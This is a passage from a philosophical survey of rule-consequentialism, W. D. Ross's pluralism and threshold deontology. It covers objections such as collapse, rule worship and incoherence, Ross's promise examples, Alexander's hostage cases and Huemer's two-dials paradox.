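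Ridge also argued that some of the rules would be implausible. If 90% of people already accept good rules, trying to convert your neighbours to them is arrogant, so the best code for that world would forbid it. But if only 60% accept good rules, trying to convert people might be your duty. Hooker and Fletcher answer that the code does not need a special rule about converting people. It already requires us to do good for others and to prevent disasters, so we should try to convert people if it would do enough good without requiring too much sacrifice from us.

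Ridge himself proposed choosing the code with the highest *average* value across all rates of acceptance. Hooker and Fletcher show that a single unusual result can distort the average. Suppose we test two codes at acceptance rates of 100%, 50% and 1%. Code A has a value of 100 at every rate. Code B has a value of 323 if everyone accepts it, but −10 at each of the lower rates. The averages are 100 for A and 101 for B, so Ridge must choose B, even if we could never get everyone to accept it.

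Holly Smith pointed out that choosing a fixed percentage isn't enough, because we also have to know what the other 10% believe. If they accept nearly the same rules as everyone else, the code will need far fewer rules about enforcement than if they are violent fanatics. Some rule-consequentialists, including Tim Mulgan, now avoid choosing a percentage. They ask which code it would be best to *teach* to everyone, given that some people will misunderstand it and others will ignore it. This seems the best answer to Ridge, because we then have to predict the acceptance rate instead of assuming it.

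### Does the theory collapse into act-consequentialism?

From the mid-1960s to the mid-1990s, most philosophers thought rule-consequentialism faced fatal objections. Hooker (2026) still discusses the main ones in *Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale*: collapse, rule worship, incoherence and excessive idealization.

The objection that rule-consequentialism collapses into act-consequentialism is associated with David Lyons's *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965). Suppose the best code contains the rule "Don't steal", but stealing would do slightly more good on some occasion. People would do more good by following the rule "Don't steal, except in cases like this". We can add an exception for every other case in which stealing would be best, and amend every other rule the same way. The amended code will then require exactly the same acts as act-consequentialism, and there will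 be no point in having the rules.

This is a strong objection to theories that select rules by the effects of complying with them. It fails against Hooker's theory, because a code with thousands of exceptions would be impossible to teach. People who wanted to steal something would also be tempted to think an exception applied, and others would have to spend more on locks.

A critic could reply that act-consequentialism contains only one rule, "Do whatever has the best outcome", which is much easier to learn than a list. The rule is easy to memorize, but people who internalized it would have to calculate case by case, with the same problems of ignorance, bias and mistrust that lead act-consequentialists themselves to recommend ordinary rules. They would also have to care as much about strangers as about their own children. If two-level consequentialists are right about how people should make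 decisions, it is hard to see how the best code could consist of this rule.

### Rule worship and incoherence

J. J. C. Smart accused rule-consequentialists of worshipping rules. In an example from 1956, he promises a friend dying on a desert island that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, he realises that a hospital could do more good with the money, and nobody else knows about the promise. Smart could understand doing something because it would do the most good, but not because it belongs to a *class* of acts that usually do the most good.

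The disaster clause answers part of this objection. If the hospital would use the money to save many lives, Hooker can agree that Smart should break the promise. If the hospital would do only slightly more good than the jockey club, Hooker's code requires Smart to keep his word, as most people would expect. But Smart would still ask why a *consequentialist* should keep a promise when breaking it would do even a little more good.

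Many critics think rule-consequentialism is incoherent. Its supporters choose rules for the good they do, then tell people to follow them even when breaking them would do more good. A judge, for example, might have to acquit an innocent man even if convicting him would prevent a riot.

Hooker replies that the theory contains only two claims: that we should select rules by their consequences, and that these rules determine which acts are wrong. Neither claim requires us always to maximize the good, and rule-consequentialists need not have that goal themselves. They may simply want to act in ways they can defend impartially, and believe that following the best rules is the way to do so. Susan Wolf makes a similar point by treating morality as a social practice. People can believe that the practice exists to promote the general good without making this the purpose of their own lives.

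Rule-consequentialists can give this reply only if they did not adopt the theory out of a commitment to doing the most good. Hooker instead argues that the theory fits our considered moral judgements at least as well as its rivals do, and that it also provides an impartial principle that explains them. He starts from what we believe about killing, promises and families, and never assumes that only outcomes matter.

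In *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism*, Rajczi agrees that Hooker has answered the usual form of the objection, but offers another. If more well-being is better, we seem to have a moral reason to produce more of it. So whenever breaking a rule would produce more well-being, we seem to have the most moral reason to break it. Rule-consequentialists say that breaking the rule would be wrong, so they must explain what reason for keeping it outweighs the reason to do more good.

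Rule-consequentialists could say that well-being is not the only source of moral reasons, and that the rules provide reasons too. Woodard develops an answer of this kind, on which we have a reason to keep promises because the best code tells us to. That makes the theory consistent, but a deontologist will say that we have a more direct reason to keep a promise, which is that we made it to someone. Rajczi concludes that the problem is a drawback and not a fatal flaw, and that we can assess it only by comparing the whole theory with its rivals. This seems right, since act-consequentialists and deontologists also have to accept some unwelcome claims.

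### What if other people don't follow the rules?

An ideal code might give bad advice in a world that is far from ideal. If everyone accepted a rule against all violence, there would be no wars, but if a few armed people rejected it, everyone else would be at their mercy. In an example from *Ideal Code, Real World*, ten people fall from a ship, and I am one of ten people on deck who could easily throw lifejackets. I throw one and see that nobody else is helping. If everyone had internalized a rule to throw one lifejacket, all ten would survive. So it seems that rule-consequentialists must let me stop after one and leave the other nine to drown.

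Hooker can avoid this result. If 90% of people accepted the one-lifejacket rule, we would expect one of the ten people on deck to do nothing, so someone would drown. A better code would tell people to throw another lifejacket if one was still needed. Hooker also argues that the rules about helping others and preventing disasters should not limit our duty to what would be enough if everyone did their share. I must therefore keep throwing lifejackets, at least until the sacrifice becomes too great.

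Lyons had raised the opposite problem, in which a rule requires sacrifices that do no good. Suppose the best code requires all of us to limit our activities to protect the environment. If nobody else complies, I will make a large sacrifice and the environment will be no better off. Lyons thought it would be unfair to require this of me. Douglas Portmore adds that I would not have sufficient reason to do it, even though rule-consequentialism would require it.

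Derek Parfit, who defended a form of rule-consequentialism, replied that we should choose rules that work well at different levels of acceptance. One such rule would be not to make sacrifices that "would do no good whatever". That deals with Portmore's case but creates another problem. Voiron and Puumala note that rule-consequentialism is attractive partly because it can require us to cut our emissions even if no individual's emissions make a difference. But if each person's sacrifice does no good, Parfit's rule might excuse everyone from cutting emissions. To avoid this, a rule-consequentialist would have to count tiny or merely possible benefits as some good, or apply the exception only when too few other people are complying.

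### Does the theory give the right explanation?

Even if rule-consequentialists reach the right verdicts, they may give the wrong reasons for them. They condemn the surgeon because of what would happen if people in general accepted a code that allowed such killings. Most people think the surgeon should refuse because of what he would be doing to the young man. And if people were so trusting that no such code could frighten them away from doctors, the best code might permit the operation. A deontologist will say that the young man's right not to be killed does not depend on whether the code would frighten other patients.

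Rule-consequentialists can reply that we need rules for people as they are, and that our intuitions about creatures very different from us are unreliable. They can also challenge deontologists to offer a better theory. W. D. Ross's list of duties contains many of the same rules as Hooker's code, but Ross held that no deeper principle unifies them. Hooker's theory at least offers a single explanation of why we should keep promises, refrain from killing, look after our children and sometimes break a rule to prevent a disaster.

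## Can several basic duties be weighed without a single master principle?

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) agreed with consequentialists that we have a duty to produce as much good as we can, and thought we ought to do so when no other duty applies. But other duties usually do apply, and he gave them weight of their own.

Ross's main opponents were the *ideal utilitarians*, such as G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall, who were act-consequentialists but did not think pleasure was the only good. He objected that on their view other people matter to me only as "possible beneficiaries" of what I do. I may also have made promises to them, borrowed from them or injured them, and he thought each of these relations creates a duty.

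### Ross's list

Ross began with seven kinds of duty:

- *fidelity*, or keeping our promises, including implicit ones;
- *reparation*, or making up for wrongs we have done;
- *gratitude*, or returning services that others have done for us;
- *justice*, or making people's happiness match what they deserve;
- *beneficence*, or improving other people's virtue, intelligence or pleasure;
- *self-improvement*, or improving our own virtue or intelligence;
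- *non-maleficence*, or not injuring others.

He did not claim that the list was complete, and he soon shortened it. Virtue is as good in me as in anyone else, and he counted happiness in proportion to virtue as a good in itself. Self-improvement and justice therefore fall under the general duty to produce good, which leaves five basic duties. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) notes that he wavered about justice, and later in the same chapter seems to treat it as a separate duty again.)

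Many other duties derive from these five. Ross thought lying is wrong because it usually injures someone and because people who enter a conversation implicitly promise to say what they think. McNaughton (1996), in *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, points out that a derived duty can lapse when its sources are missing. If Ann plays the card game Cheat with her children, nothing counts against her lying, since the players have agreed to lie and the lies hurt nobody.

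### Pro tanto duties and what we ought to do overall

Ross called a pro tanto duty a "prima facie duty". He apologised for the term because it suggests something that only appears to be a duty at first sight. He meant a real feature of an act that would make the act our duty if nothing else about it mattered morally. Gravity pulls a body in one direction, but the body's movement depends on all the forces acting on it. Similarly, an act may tend to be wrong because it breaks a promise and right because it relieves distress, and whether we ought to do it depends on everything about it. The right act is the available one with the greatest balance of pro tanto rightness over pro tanto wrongness.

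Suppose Ann has promised to meet Bob for coffee, and on the way she comes across a road accident whose victims need first aid. She ought to stop and help, but her promise still counts. Ross thought that someone in her position should feel compunction, though not shame, and should make it up to Bob somehow.

Ross also thought that we can know our pro tanto duties but can only form a considered opinion about what we ought to do overall. Children see that two matches and two matches make four, then that the same is true of balls, and eventually that two and two must always make four. Similarly, we see that we should keep particular promises before we see that promises as such create a duty. That general principle is self-evident, but only to people who are mature enough and have thought about it carefully. When duties conflict, no principle determines which should prevail. Ross compared this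 to judging a poem that is beautiful in some ways and not in others, where we can't deduce our opinion of the whole from a list of merits and defects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* therefore describes him as a generalist about pro tanto duties and a particularist about overall duty.

This contrast seems too sharp. If Ann has to miss an appointment to save a drowning child, she can be at least as sure that she should save the child as she is of any general principle about promises. Philosophers who have thought carefully about promises still disagree with Ross, so it is hard to believe that his principles are as certain as arithmetic. But a pluralist does not need that much certainty. The list of duties could be the account that best fits our considered judgements, which is also what Hooker claims for rule-consequentialism.

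### The promise worth 1,000 units

Ross's best-known argument against ideal utilitarianism uses an artificially simple case. Suppose Ann can produce 1,000 units of good for Bob by keeping a promise to him, or 1,001 units for Carol, to whom she has promised nothing. All other consequences are equally good. An ideal utilitarian must tell Ann to break her promise, but Ross thought only a much larger difference would justify this. He thought the same even if the 1,001 units would go to Bob himself, because Ann promised him a particular service, not just some benefit.

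Utilitarians reply that the other consequences are never equally good. Keeping a promise strengthens people's trust in each other, and breaking one weakens it. If the gain in trust is worth *x* units and the loss is worth *y*, keeping the promise produces 1,000 + *x* units and breaking it produces only 1,001 − *y*.

Ross answered by increasing the benefit to Carol to 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z*, where *z* is some small amount. After we subtract *y* for the loss of trust, breaking the promise produces 1,000 + *x* + *z*, which is *z* more than keeping it. If *x* is 20, *y* is 30 and *z* is 1, keeping the promise produces 1,020 units and breaking it produces 1,051 − 30 = 1,021. The utilitarian must again tell Ann to break her word for the sake of one unit. Ross also suspected that utilitarians exaggerate how much a single broken promise affects trust. He asked whether one of two men dying alone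 together stops being bound by a promise to the other because nobody else will ever hear of it.

Anyone who shares Ross's judgement about Ann has to accept that a promise matters apart from its consequences. But a classical utilitarian who is willing to revise common sense can say that Ann should break her promise. We also may not have reliable intuitions about a difference of one part in a thousand. The example is more awkward for ideal utilitarians, most of whom claimed that their theory fitted common sense.

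W. A. Pickard-Cambridge replied to Ross in 1932 with cases in which promises seem to lose their force when keeping them would do no good. In one, Chuck promises to replace a string on Peter's violin, but Peter then falls ill and will never be able to play again. In another, a rich miser dresses as a pauper and gets Richard to promise him $100. Ross answered that we must interpret promises sensibly. Chuck and Peter both assumed that Peter would be able to use the violin, and the miser had broken the implied agreement to tell the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Ross suggests that utilitarians can better explain why we interpret promises this way, since doing so is usually beneficial.

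Ross's last example is harder for ideal utilitarians. A dying man leaves his property to B, who promises to give it to C. Nobody else knows about the promise, and D could make better use of the property than C. Ross thought it would be outrageous for B to give it to D. Some ideal utilitarians can agree, because they count breaking a promise as bad in itself. But if a broken promise is equally bad whoever breaks it, they must also say B should break this promise whenever doing so would stop two strangers from breaking similar ones.

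### Could we write the exceptions into the duties?

Ross thought there are no general rules for comparing conflicting duties, and quoted Aristotle's remark that "the decision rests with perception". *Specificationists* try instead to remove the conflicts by writing the exceptions into each duty. On their view, Ann's duty was always something like "Keep your promises, unless you can prevent serious harm by breaking a trivial one." At the scene of the accident, this duty does not require her to meet Bob, so it doesn't conflict with her duty to help the victims. If she could state all her duties this fully, she could deduce what to do.

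But Ann has to work out which exceptions to include. It seems she must first judge that the victims' injuries matter more than coffee with Bob, and then amend the rule to match. If so, the rule merely records the result of weighing. Specificationists can answer that we may revise a principle to fit better with our other beliefs, without comparing the strength of two duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* describes such a method, in which we "prune and adjust" our commitments until they support each other. Ann might come to understand friendship as a relationship in which people do not expect each other to walk past an accident. This is an alternative to weighing, but deciding which revision fits best still takes judgement.

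Another problem is that specificationists seem to leave out real moral conflicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* reports Jonathan Dancy's complaint that if our principles can never conflict, we can't make sense of cases with moral reasons on both sides. If Ann's promise did not apply that afternoon, it is puzzling that she should make it up to Bob. A specificationist could add a separate duty to compensate people whose plans we upset. But Ross explains her duty to Bob more simply by saying that the promise still counted.

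### Is the list an unconnected heap?

H. W. B. Joseph objected in 1931 that our obligations are not a "heap" of unrelated ones, and John Rawls later called a theory with no account of how to weigh its principles "half a conception". Ross answered this kind of objection by saying that "loyalty to the facts" is worth more than symmetry. He pointed out that ideal utilitarians also drew up their list of goods by reflecting on what we really think.

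McNaughton adds that Ross does systematise common-sense morality, because he explains many duties by a few basic ones. Euclid's geometry is a system even though it has five axioms rather than one. We can also argue about which duties are basic, by showing that one is an instance of another or that one is missing. For example, honesty may be a separate basic duty, since a harmless lie can still bypass someone's will in an objectionable way.

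David Phillips proposed a more unified version in 2019. He argues that we have a reason to benefit anyone, and that promises, past wrongs and past favours *intensify* our reason to benefit particular people. If I can help either a stranger or someone who once helped me, I have more reason to help my benefactor. This connects fidelity, reparation and gratitude to beneficence, but it doesn't account for non-maleficence, which Phillips no longer treats as basic. He says that harming people is especially bad because it involves wanting something bad to happen to them. That doesn't explain why it is wrong to harm one person to prevent harm to two, and the surgeon in Transplant might not *want* the young man to suffer at all. Pluralists who want to condemn the surgeon would do better to keep the less unified list, with non-maleficence as a basic duty.

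### Does weighing give any guidance?

Ross answered this objection partly by arguing that his opponents face it too. Ideal utilitarians have no formula for comparing knowledge with pleasure, and hedonists can't trace all the pleasures and pains an act will cause. That is a good reply to anyone who claims to have an exact method, but it doesn't help Ann decide.

He did say that the duties not to harm people and to keep promises usually outweigh the duty to benefit people. McNaughton shows that we can explain some of these judgements without such a ranking. If we kill one person to save one other, the gain and the loss are about equal, so beneficence favours neither choice and the duty not to harm decides the matter. In Transplant, where five lives are at stake, that duty has to outweigh a large surplus of good.

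Sidgwick thought that we can rationally resolve a conflict between two principles only by appealing to a third that is more general and better supported. On Rawls's alternative account of justification, we sometimes revise a particular judgement to fit a principle and sometimes revise the principle instead. But the metaphor of weight is unlikely to help pluralists much. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral reasoning points out, calling Ann's duty to the victims "stronger" may be just another way of saying that she ought to help them. Ross's list is more useful as a guide to what she should look for, such as promises she has made or people she might injure. She can then compare her situation with clearer cases.

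### Can the same factor count differently in different cases?

Those comparisons would be unreliable if a factor that counts against one act could count in favour of another. Dancy thinks this happens with reasons of every kind. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But suppose I know that a drug has swapped red and blue in my vision. Its red appearance is then a reason to believe it is blue. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but may count in its favour if I am protesting against a law that interferes in people's private lives. *Particularists* such as Dancy conclude that moral thought does not depend on principles, including principles about pro tanto duties.

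Crisp (2007) objects in *Ethics without reasons?* that Dancy's examples do not involve ultimate reasons. This helps pluralists, because Ross derived the duty to obey the law from gratitude, fidelity and beneficence. If a law does no good, the duty to obey it loses one of its sources, and if breaking it would help get it repealed, beneficence favours breaking it. The basic duties stay the same in both cases. Crisp also finds it hard to believe that causing suffering to an animal that cannot reason could ever fail to count against an act.

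Fidelity is a harder case, since Richard's promise to the miser seems to have no force at all. Dancy allows for *default reasons*, which according to a review of *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) always count the same way "unless something prevents" them from doing so. A pluralist could say that promises are default reasons and that fraud prevents this one from counting. Or the pluralist could say that only promises obtained without fraud create a duty, writing an exception into the duty as a specificationist would. That seems a small concession, because a duty with a few conditions can conflict with other duties and still has to be weighed against them.

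A factor that always counts on the same side may not always count by the same amount. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, traced the mistake in Rachels's argument about the two drownings to the assumption that each factor makes a fixed contribution and that we can add the contributions up. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, illustrates the problem with a view he takes from Kant, on which happiness makes things better when the person is virtuous but worse when they are vicious. Ross thought that undeserved pleasure is not good in the way that innocent pleasure is, so he could hardly insist that every factor has a fixed value.

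He did not need to, because he had already denied that we can work out the whole from its parts when he compared moral judgement to judging a poem. Brown argues that a more careful kind of addition, which avoids counting overlapping parts twice, is compatible with Kant's view. But it puts almost no limits on how good the whole can be, so it would be of little use for calculating the answer. Pluralists can therefore accept Kagan's point, though they must then treat a clear case only as evidence about a difficult one. Even if a promise outweighed a certain benefit last week, a similar promise may not outweigh a similar benefit today.

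### Does pluralism turn into consequentialism?

Ross thinks consequences matter but don't decide everything. He allows a large enough benefit to justify breaking a promise, which is largely why Anscombe classed him with the consequentialists, but the benefit has to outweigh the promise itself as well as the good that keeping it would do. Suppose, for illustration, that Ann keeping her promise to Bob would give him 1,000 units of good, and that the promise itself has as much weight as another 300. If breaking it would produce 1,200 units for Carol, Ross would tell Ann to keep it, whereas a consequentialist who gives promises no value in themselves would tell her to break it. If breaking it would produce 1,400 units, both would tell her to break it, but only Ross would say that she still owes Bob something.

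In *Deontology*, Rawling describes constraints similarly. The reason not to kill an innocent person can be finite in strength but still stronger than the value of not killing would justify. Killing could then be wrong even when it would do more good, but permissible if enough were at stake.

Pluralists may even be able to accept some absolute prohibitions. McNaughton suggests that the duty not to harm could be pro tanto in general, so that we may inflict a slight injury to avert a disaster, while no amount of good could justify killing an innocent child. The good achieved would still count in favour of the killing.

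## At what point does a moral prohibition give way?

McNaughton's suggestion that no amount of good could justify killing an innocent child is a form of absolutism, the view that some constraints hold no matter how bad the results of respecting them are. Threshold deontologists think that even the constraint against killing gives way when enough is at stake, so they have to say how much is enough.

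### Absolutism and catastrophe

In Kant's most notorious example, a murderer comes to your door and asks whether your friend is hiding inside. In *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy* (1797), a reply to Benjamin Constant, Kant held that if you answer, you must answer truthfully. Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant’s ‘murderer at the door’*, explains that this applies even when only a confident lie might save your friend, and that interpreters have called Kant's essay "grotesque" and "morally perverse". Kant pointed out that your friend might have slipped out of the house, in which case a lie might send the murderer after him. But the truth is much more likely to get him killed, so this is a poor reason for telling it.

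Absolutists don't have to agree with Kant about lying. In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, Anscombe allowed that it could be just to blow up someone's machine without permission if the explosion would divert a flood. But she thought it unjust in all circumstances to have an innocent person executed, and she refused to debate exceptions. *Two Cases of Moral Corruption* cites her remark that anyone who really thinks this is an open question shows "a corrupt mind".

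That is understandable as a remark about character, because we would not trust a judge who kept a list of circumstances in which to frame an innocent person. But people can ask whether there are any exceptions without hoping to find one, and the question remains open if we refuse to discuss it.

Suppose Ann can find a hidden nuclear device only by torturing Bob, who is innocent, and a million people will die if she doesn't find it. An absolutist about torture must say that she should let them die. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people would regard this verdict as a reductio ad absurdum of deontology. Absolutists can answer that the bomber, not Ann, would be responsible for the deaths. They can't give that answer if the threat is a disease and torturing Bob is the only way to get the cure.

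Absolutists can also consistently accept the verdict, but this needs a very strong argument, which the usual defences of constraints don't provide. Woollard's defence, for example, gives Bob authority over his own body but doesn't imply that this authority is unlimited. Absolutists also need to say what we should do when an act only *might* kill an innocent person. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, thinks this problem could make their theory irrelevant or absurdly demanding.

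Some philosophers try to avoid the choice. Bernard Williams thought that such situations are beyond morality, and that we would simply do what we had to, which might include torturing Bob. This gives Ann no guidance when she most needs it. Others say that torturing Bob would be wrong but that Ann would deserve praise for it, which means they would admire her for doing what they tell her not to do.

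### Fixed and sliding thresholds

The more common response is threshold deontology, on which constraints hold until the harm to be prevented is large enough. There are two main versions:

- *Fixed threshold.* You may break a constraint only if this prevents a harm of at least *T*, whichever constraint it is.
- *Sliding threshold.* You may break a constraint only if this prevents a harm of at least *k* × *w*, where *w* measures how serious a wrong it is to break that constraint in that way.

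For illustration, let *T* be 1,000 deaths and *k* be 500 deaths. Let *w* be 1 for an hour's torture and 4 for a month's, so that the sliding thresholds are 500 and 2,000 deaths. The views then give these verdicts on torturing one innocent person:

| | To save 2 | To save 1,000 | To save 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolutism | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Fixed threshold | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
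| Sliding threshold, an hour's torture | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Sliding threshold, a month's torture | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |

A fixed threshold seems hopeless as a general theory. If *T* is high enough to protect people from torture, then Ann may not break a lunch appointment even to save 999 lives. A sliding threshold avoids this problem, as Hooker's disaster clause does for rule-consequentialists.

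But simple proportions don't always work either. Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, imagines someone who thinks we may kill ten innocent people only if doing so saves ten thousand, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. Suppose we could save the human race of 7 billion only by using an atomic bomb that would kill 10 million. That ratio is only 700 to 1, so under this rule we would have to let humanity die out. Wonnell doubts that a linear rule could fit our judgements about both cases.

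### Why that number?

Anthony Ellis argued in 1992 that any threshold will be arbitrary. Suppose terrorists have hijacked a plane with 400 people on board and will blow it up unless we murder someone. Threshold deontologists typically say we may not murder one person to save one other, but we may do it to save 400. Somewhere in between, the act must change from wrong to right. Thomas Nagel suggested fifty lives, but why would it be wrong to kill one person to save 49 others if it is right to do it to save fifty? Ellis thought there could be no good answer, because murder is wrong in itself while the rescue matters because of its consequences, and we have no scale for comparing the two.

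Threshold deontologists can reply that the boundary is vague. No exact minute separates evening from night, but noon is clearly not night. Similarly, we can be confident that two lives are too few to justify torture and that a million are enough. Woollard made the same point about the rules in Hooker's code. The reply answers the demand for an exact number, but it doesn't explain why the blurred boundary is around fifty rather than five thousand.

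In *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, Cook (2017) tries to use common sense to explain where a prohibition gives way. He replaces the single threshold with a range. For example, murdering one person might be forbidden if it saves fewer than 50 people, optional if it saves between 50 and 100, and required if it saves more than 100. He thinks the range begins where people on average become unsure what to do and ends where they become sure that the killing is right. We could therefore find the range by asking people about many cases. Their answers might differ between cultures, and Cook doubts that any one culture has all the right ones.

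Larry Alexander, a legal philosopher, objected that even if almost everyone favoured the number 56, he would want a deeper explanation of why their intuition should settle the matter. Ellis added that people must be able to criticise the morality of their own group. Cook answers that they can, and that thresholds may move as people reflect. But if a group's average judgement *makes* the threshold correct, a society willing to torture one person to save three would be right to do so until it changed its mind. It seems better to treat common judgements as evidence about where the threshold is. Even then, a survey could not show that a threshold exists, since Cook excludes the answers of absolutists and act-consequentialists as contrary to common sense.

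### Do the reasons for constraints imply a limit?

Michael Moore, a leading threshold deontologist, compares a constraint to a dam. Water builds up behind a dam long before it spills over. Likewise, bad consequences can count against respecting a constraint before there are enough of them to override it. The comparison makes the threshold look less like an exception that deontologists invented to escape counterexamples.

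Moore makes a related argument in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a reply to Alexander. He holds that the most stringent obligation prevails both below the threshold and above it. If our obligation to save people becomes more stringent as their number grows, while our obligation not to torture Bob stays the same, we should expect the first to overtake the second eventually, without any special principle about catastrophes. Moore recognises that we need to define "stringency" independently of which obligation wins. If we can, his argument explains why there is a threshold, though we still need judgement to say where it is.

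Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, argues that the limit on a prohibition comes from respect for persons. In her example, a bomb will kill 10,001 people unless Janik removes a detonator hidden inside an innocent bystander, which will kill the bystander. Respect forbids Janik to treat the bystander in certain ways, but Johnson thinks it also requires him to acknowledge everyone else whose life depends on his choice, and he fails to do so if no number of them could change what he does. Doing harm is still worse than allowing it, so far more than two lives must be at stake before he may kill.

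An absolutist could say that the 10,001 people do affect what Janik should do. He must give up his fortune or risk his career to save them, and the only thing he may not do is kill for them. That seems a fair reply to the charge that absolutists ignore these people. But Johnson makes a good point that if dignity belongs equally to everyone, it is not obvious why respect for it should always favour the one person over the thousands.

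### Alexander's hostages

In *Deontology at the Threshold*, Alexander (2000) argues against Moore's view. Cook discusses three of Alexander's cases, which all assume that the police may torture one innocent person if and only if at least 100 lives are at stake.

In one case, a terrorist has hidden 100 hostages who will die when a bomb goes off. The police begin to torture his innocent mother on live television, and he reveals where one hostage is. Only 99 are now in danger, so it seems the police must stop. They will then have tortured someone to save a single life, which the theory was supposed to forbid.

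Cook replies that the police should continue, because saving all 100 is what justifies the torture from start to finish. He adds that if the terrorist stops talking after 50 rescues, the torture was never permissible. Whether the torture is permissible then depends on something the police could not know when they began. It would be more plausible to make it depend on what they had good reason to expect. A defender of a sliding threshold can also say that the remaining torture is a less serious wrong than the torture as a whole, so fewer lives can justify finishing it.

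The next case begins with 99 hostages, one short of the threshold for torture. A man in a wheelchair is close enough to the bomb that the blast might injure him but would not kill him. The police trick him into moving closer, so that the bomb would now kill 100 people, and then torture the terrorist's mother and save everyone. Even the man in the wheelchair may be better off, since he is no longer at risk of injury. If the torture is permissible here, anyone who is one life short of a threshold can make torture or killing permissible by putting one more person in danger.

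Cook thinks the police may not trick the man, because they would be using him as a means to torturing someone else. But he accepts that once the man is in danger, the torture becomes permissible. The police could therefore make a terrible act permissible by first committing a smaller wrong. Threshold deontologists could say instead that people whom the police endanger to reach the threshold don't count towards it. The mother could reasonably complain that the police should not be able to strengthen their case against her by their own wrongdoing. Alexander thinks threshold deontologists should say something similar about volunteers, who might otherwise sit down beside the bomb to make the torture permissible.

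In the last case there are 100 hostages, and the police have the terrorist's innocent brother and sister. They aren't sure that he will give in if they torture only one, so they torture both. Saving 100 people justifies torturing one person but not two. Alexander asks whether the police have violated the rights of both or of only one, and if only one, which. The best answer seems to be both, because the police carried out a single plan that the number of hostages did not justify, and the brother and sister have the same complaint about being tortured under it.

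### What happens above the threshold?

On some descriptions of threshold deontology, consequentialism takes over once enough lives are at stake, which could mean that we should then do whatever has the best outcome. Suppose torturing a terrorist's brother would save 1,000 hostages, and torturing his sister as well would save one more, who is in a different building. If death is worse than torture, this reading would require torturing both. But it is hard to believe that the threat to the 1,000 makes it permissible to torture the sister to save one other person.

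A better rule would require each violation to prevent enough harm to justify it. The police could then torture the brother but not the sister. Under this rule, the constraint still applies above the threshold, but the harm prevented outweighs it.

Johnson also thinks that it still applies, and supports this with a comparison. Claudia, a rich entrepreneur, saves 10,000 people by giving away a million dollars that she will hardly miss. Janik saves 10,001 by killing the bystander. If Claudia is simply delighted, we admire her, but if Janik is, there is something wrong with him. He should feel what the philosopher Stephen de Wijze calls *tragic remorse*, which combines guilt about the victim with a recognition that the act was necessary. Johnson argues that feeling this remorse is how Janik continues to respect the person he kills, and uses this argument to answer Alexander's complaint that threshold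 deontologists treat such victims as expendable resources.

The comparison convincingly describes how decent people would feel. It is weaker evidence that the constraint still applies, because a consequentialist could also want people to feel terrible about killing. Remorse also does little for the bystander. The constraint would matter more if it also required Janik to look hard for another way and to compensate the bystander's family afterwards.

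### Is this still deontology?

Saul Smilansky argued in 2003 that people who accept thresholds are pluralists, not deontologists. He thinks that punishing an innocent person might be the right decision if terrorists would otherwise destroy a city, but that we cannot make that decision *as deontologists*, because punishing the innocent is a paradigm of injustice.

Cook replies that constraints come first in the theory. They prevail in nearly every real case, and breaking one remains wrong in itself even when doing so is justified overall, so we owe the victim an apology or some other amends. He concedes that a theory with very low thresholds would not count as deontology.

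This is partly a dispute about the word "deontologist". Threshold deontologists accept constraints, which is usually enough to make someone a deontologist. Smilansky is right that most of them rely on two kinds of consideration, but Ross did so openly, and it isn't clear why that should be a fault. The charge may not apply to Johnson's theory, since it derives both the constraint and its limit from respect for persons.

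A related worry, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry traces to Amartya Sen, is that a sliding threshold gives the same verdicts as a weighted form of consequentialism. Suppose Ann considers a month of torture that she inflicts herself as bad as 2,000 deaths, and always chooses the outcome she ranks best. She will torture Bob for a month to save more than 2,000 people but not to save fewer, just as the sliding rule in the table requires.

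The weight has to apply to what Ann herself does, or she would have to torture one person to stop two others from each torturing someone. So the theory that matches threshold deontology is not agent-neutral, although consequentialism usually is. Even if the two theories give the same verdicts, a threshold deontologist can still say that Ann should refuse because of what she would be doing to Bob, not because of how the outcome would rank.

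### Huemer's two dials

*A Paradox for Weak Deontology* (Huemer 2009) presents an objection that does not depend on thresholds. Huemer defines "weak deontology" as the view that it is wrong to harm someone in certain ways even to produce a greater but comparable benefit for someone else. Absolutists and threshold deontologists both accept this view.

Mary works in a prison where Carol and David are unjustly suffering electric shocks. She cannot stop the shocks, but she can turn two dials. The first increases Carol's pain and reduces David's by twice as much. The second does the reverse. The effects on their well-being are:

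| | Carol | David |
|---|---|---|
| First dial | −1 | +2 |
| Second dial | +2 | −1 |
| Both dials | +1 | +1 |

Huemer argues as follows:

1. If it is wrong to do one thing, and wrong to do a second thing given that you do the first, then it is wrong to do both.
2. If weak deontology is true, it is wrong to turn the first dial, since this tortures Carol more for David's benefit.
3. If weak deontology is true, it is also wrong to turn the second dial after turning the first, since this tortures David more for Carol's benefit.
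4. So if weak deontology is true, it is wrong to turn both.
5. But it is not wrong to turn both, since this makes both prisoners better off.

It follows that weak deontology is false. Huemer adds that it can't matter whether we count turning both dials as one act or two. If a single dial had the combined effect, Mary could surely turn it.

Deontologists might appeal to consent, since Carol and David would both prefer Mary to turn both dials rather than neither. But each could reasonably refuse consent to any increase in their own pain and insist that Mary turn only the dial that helps them. If she needs their consent, she would then have to leave both dials alone, which is worse for both of them.

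A more promising reply is that harming someone is permissible if it is an essential part of a plan that benefits everyone it affects. Huemer calls this ad hoc. He also imagines that Mary turns only the first dial and then leaves her job. Ten years later, she happens to meet the same two prisoners in another prison and turns only the second dial. He expects deontologists to say that she acts wrongly both times, and he doubts that shortening the gap to one second could make a difference.

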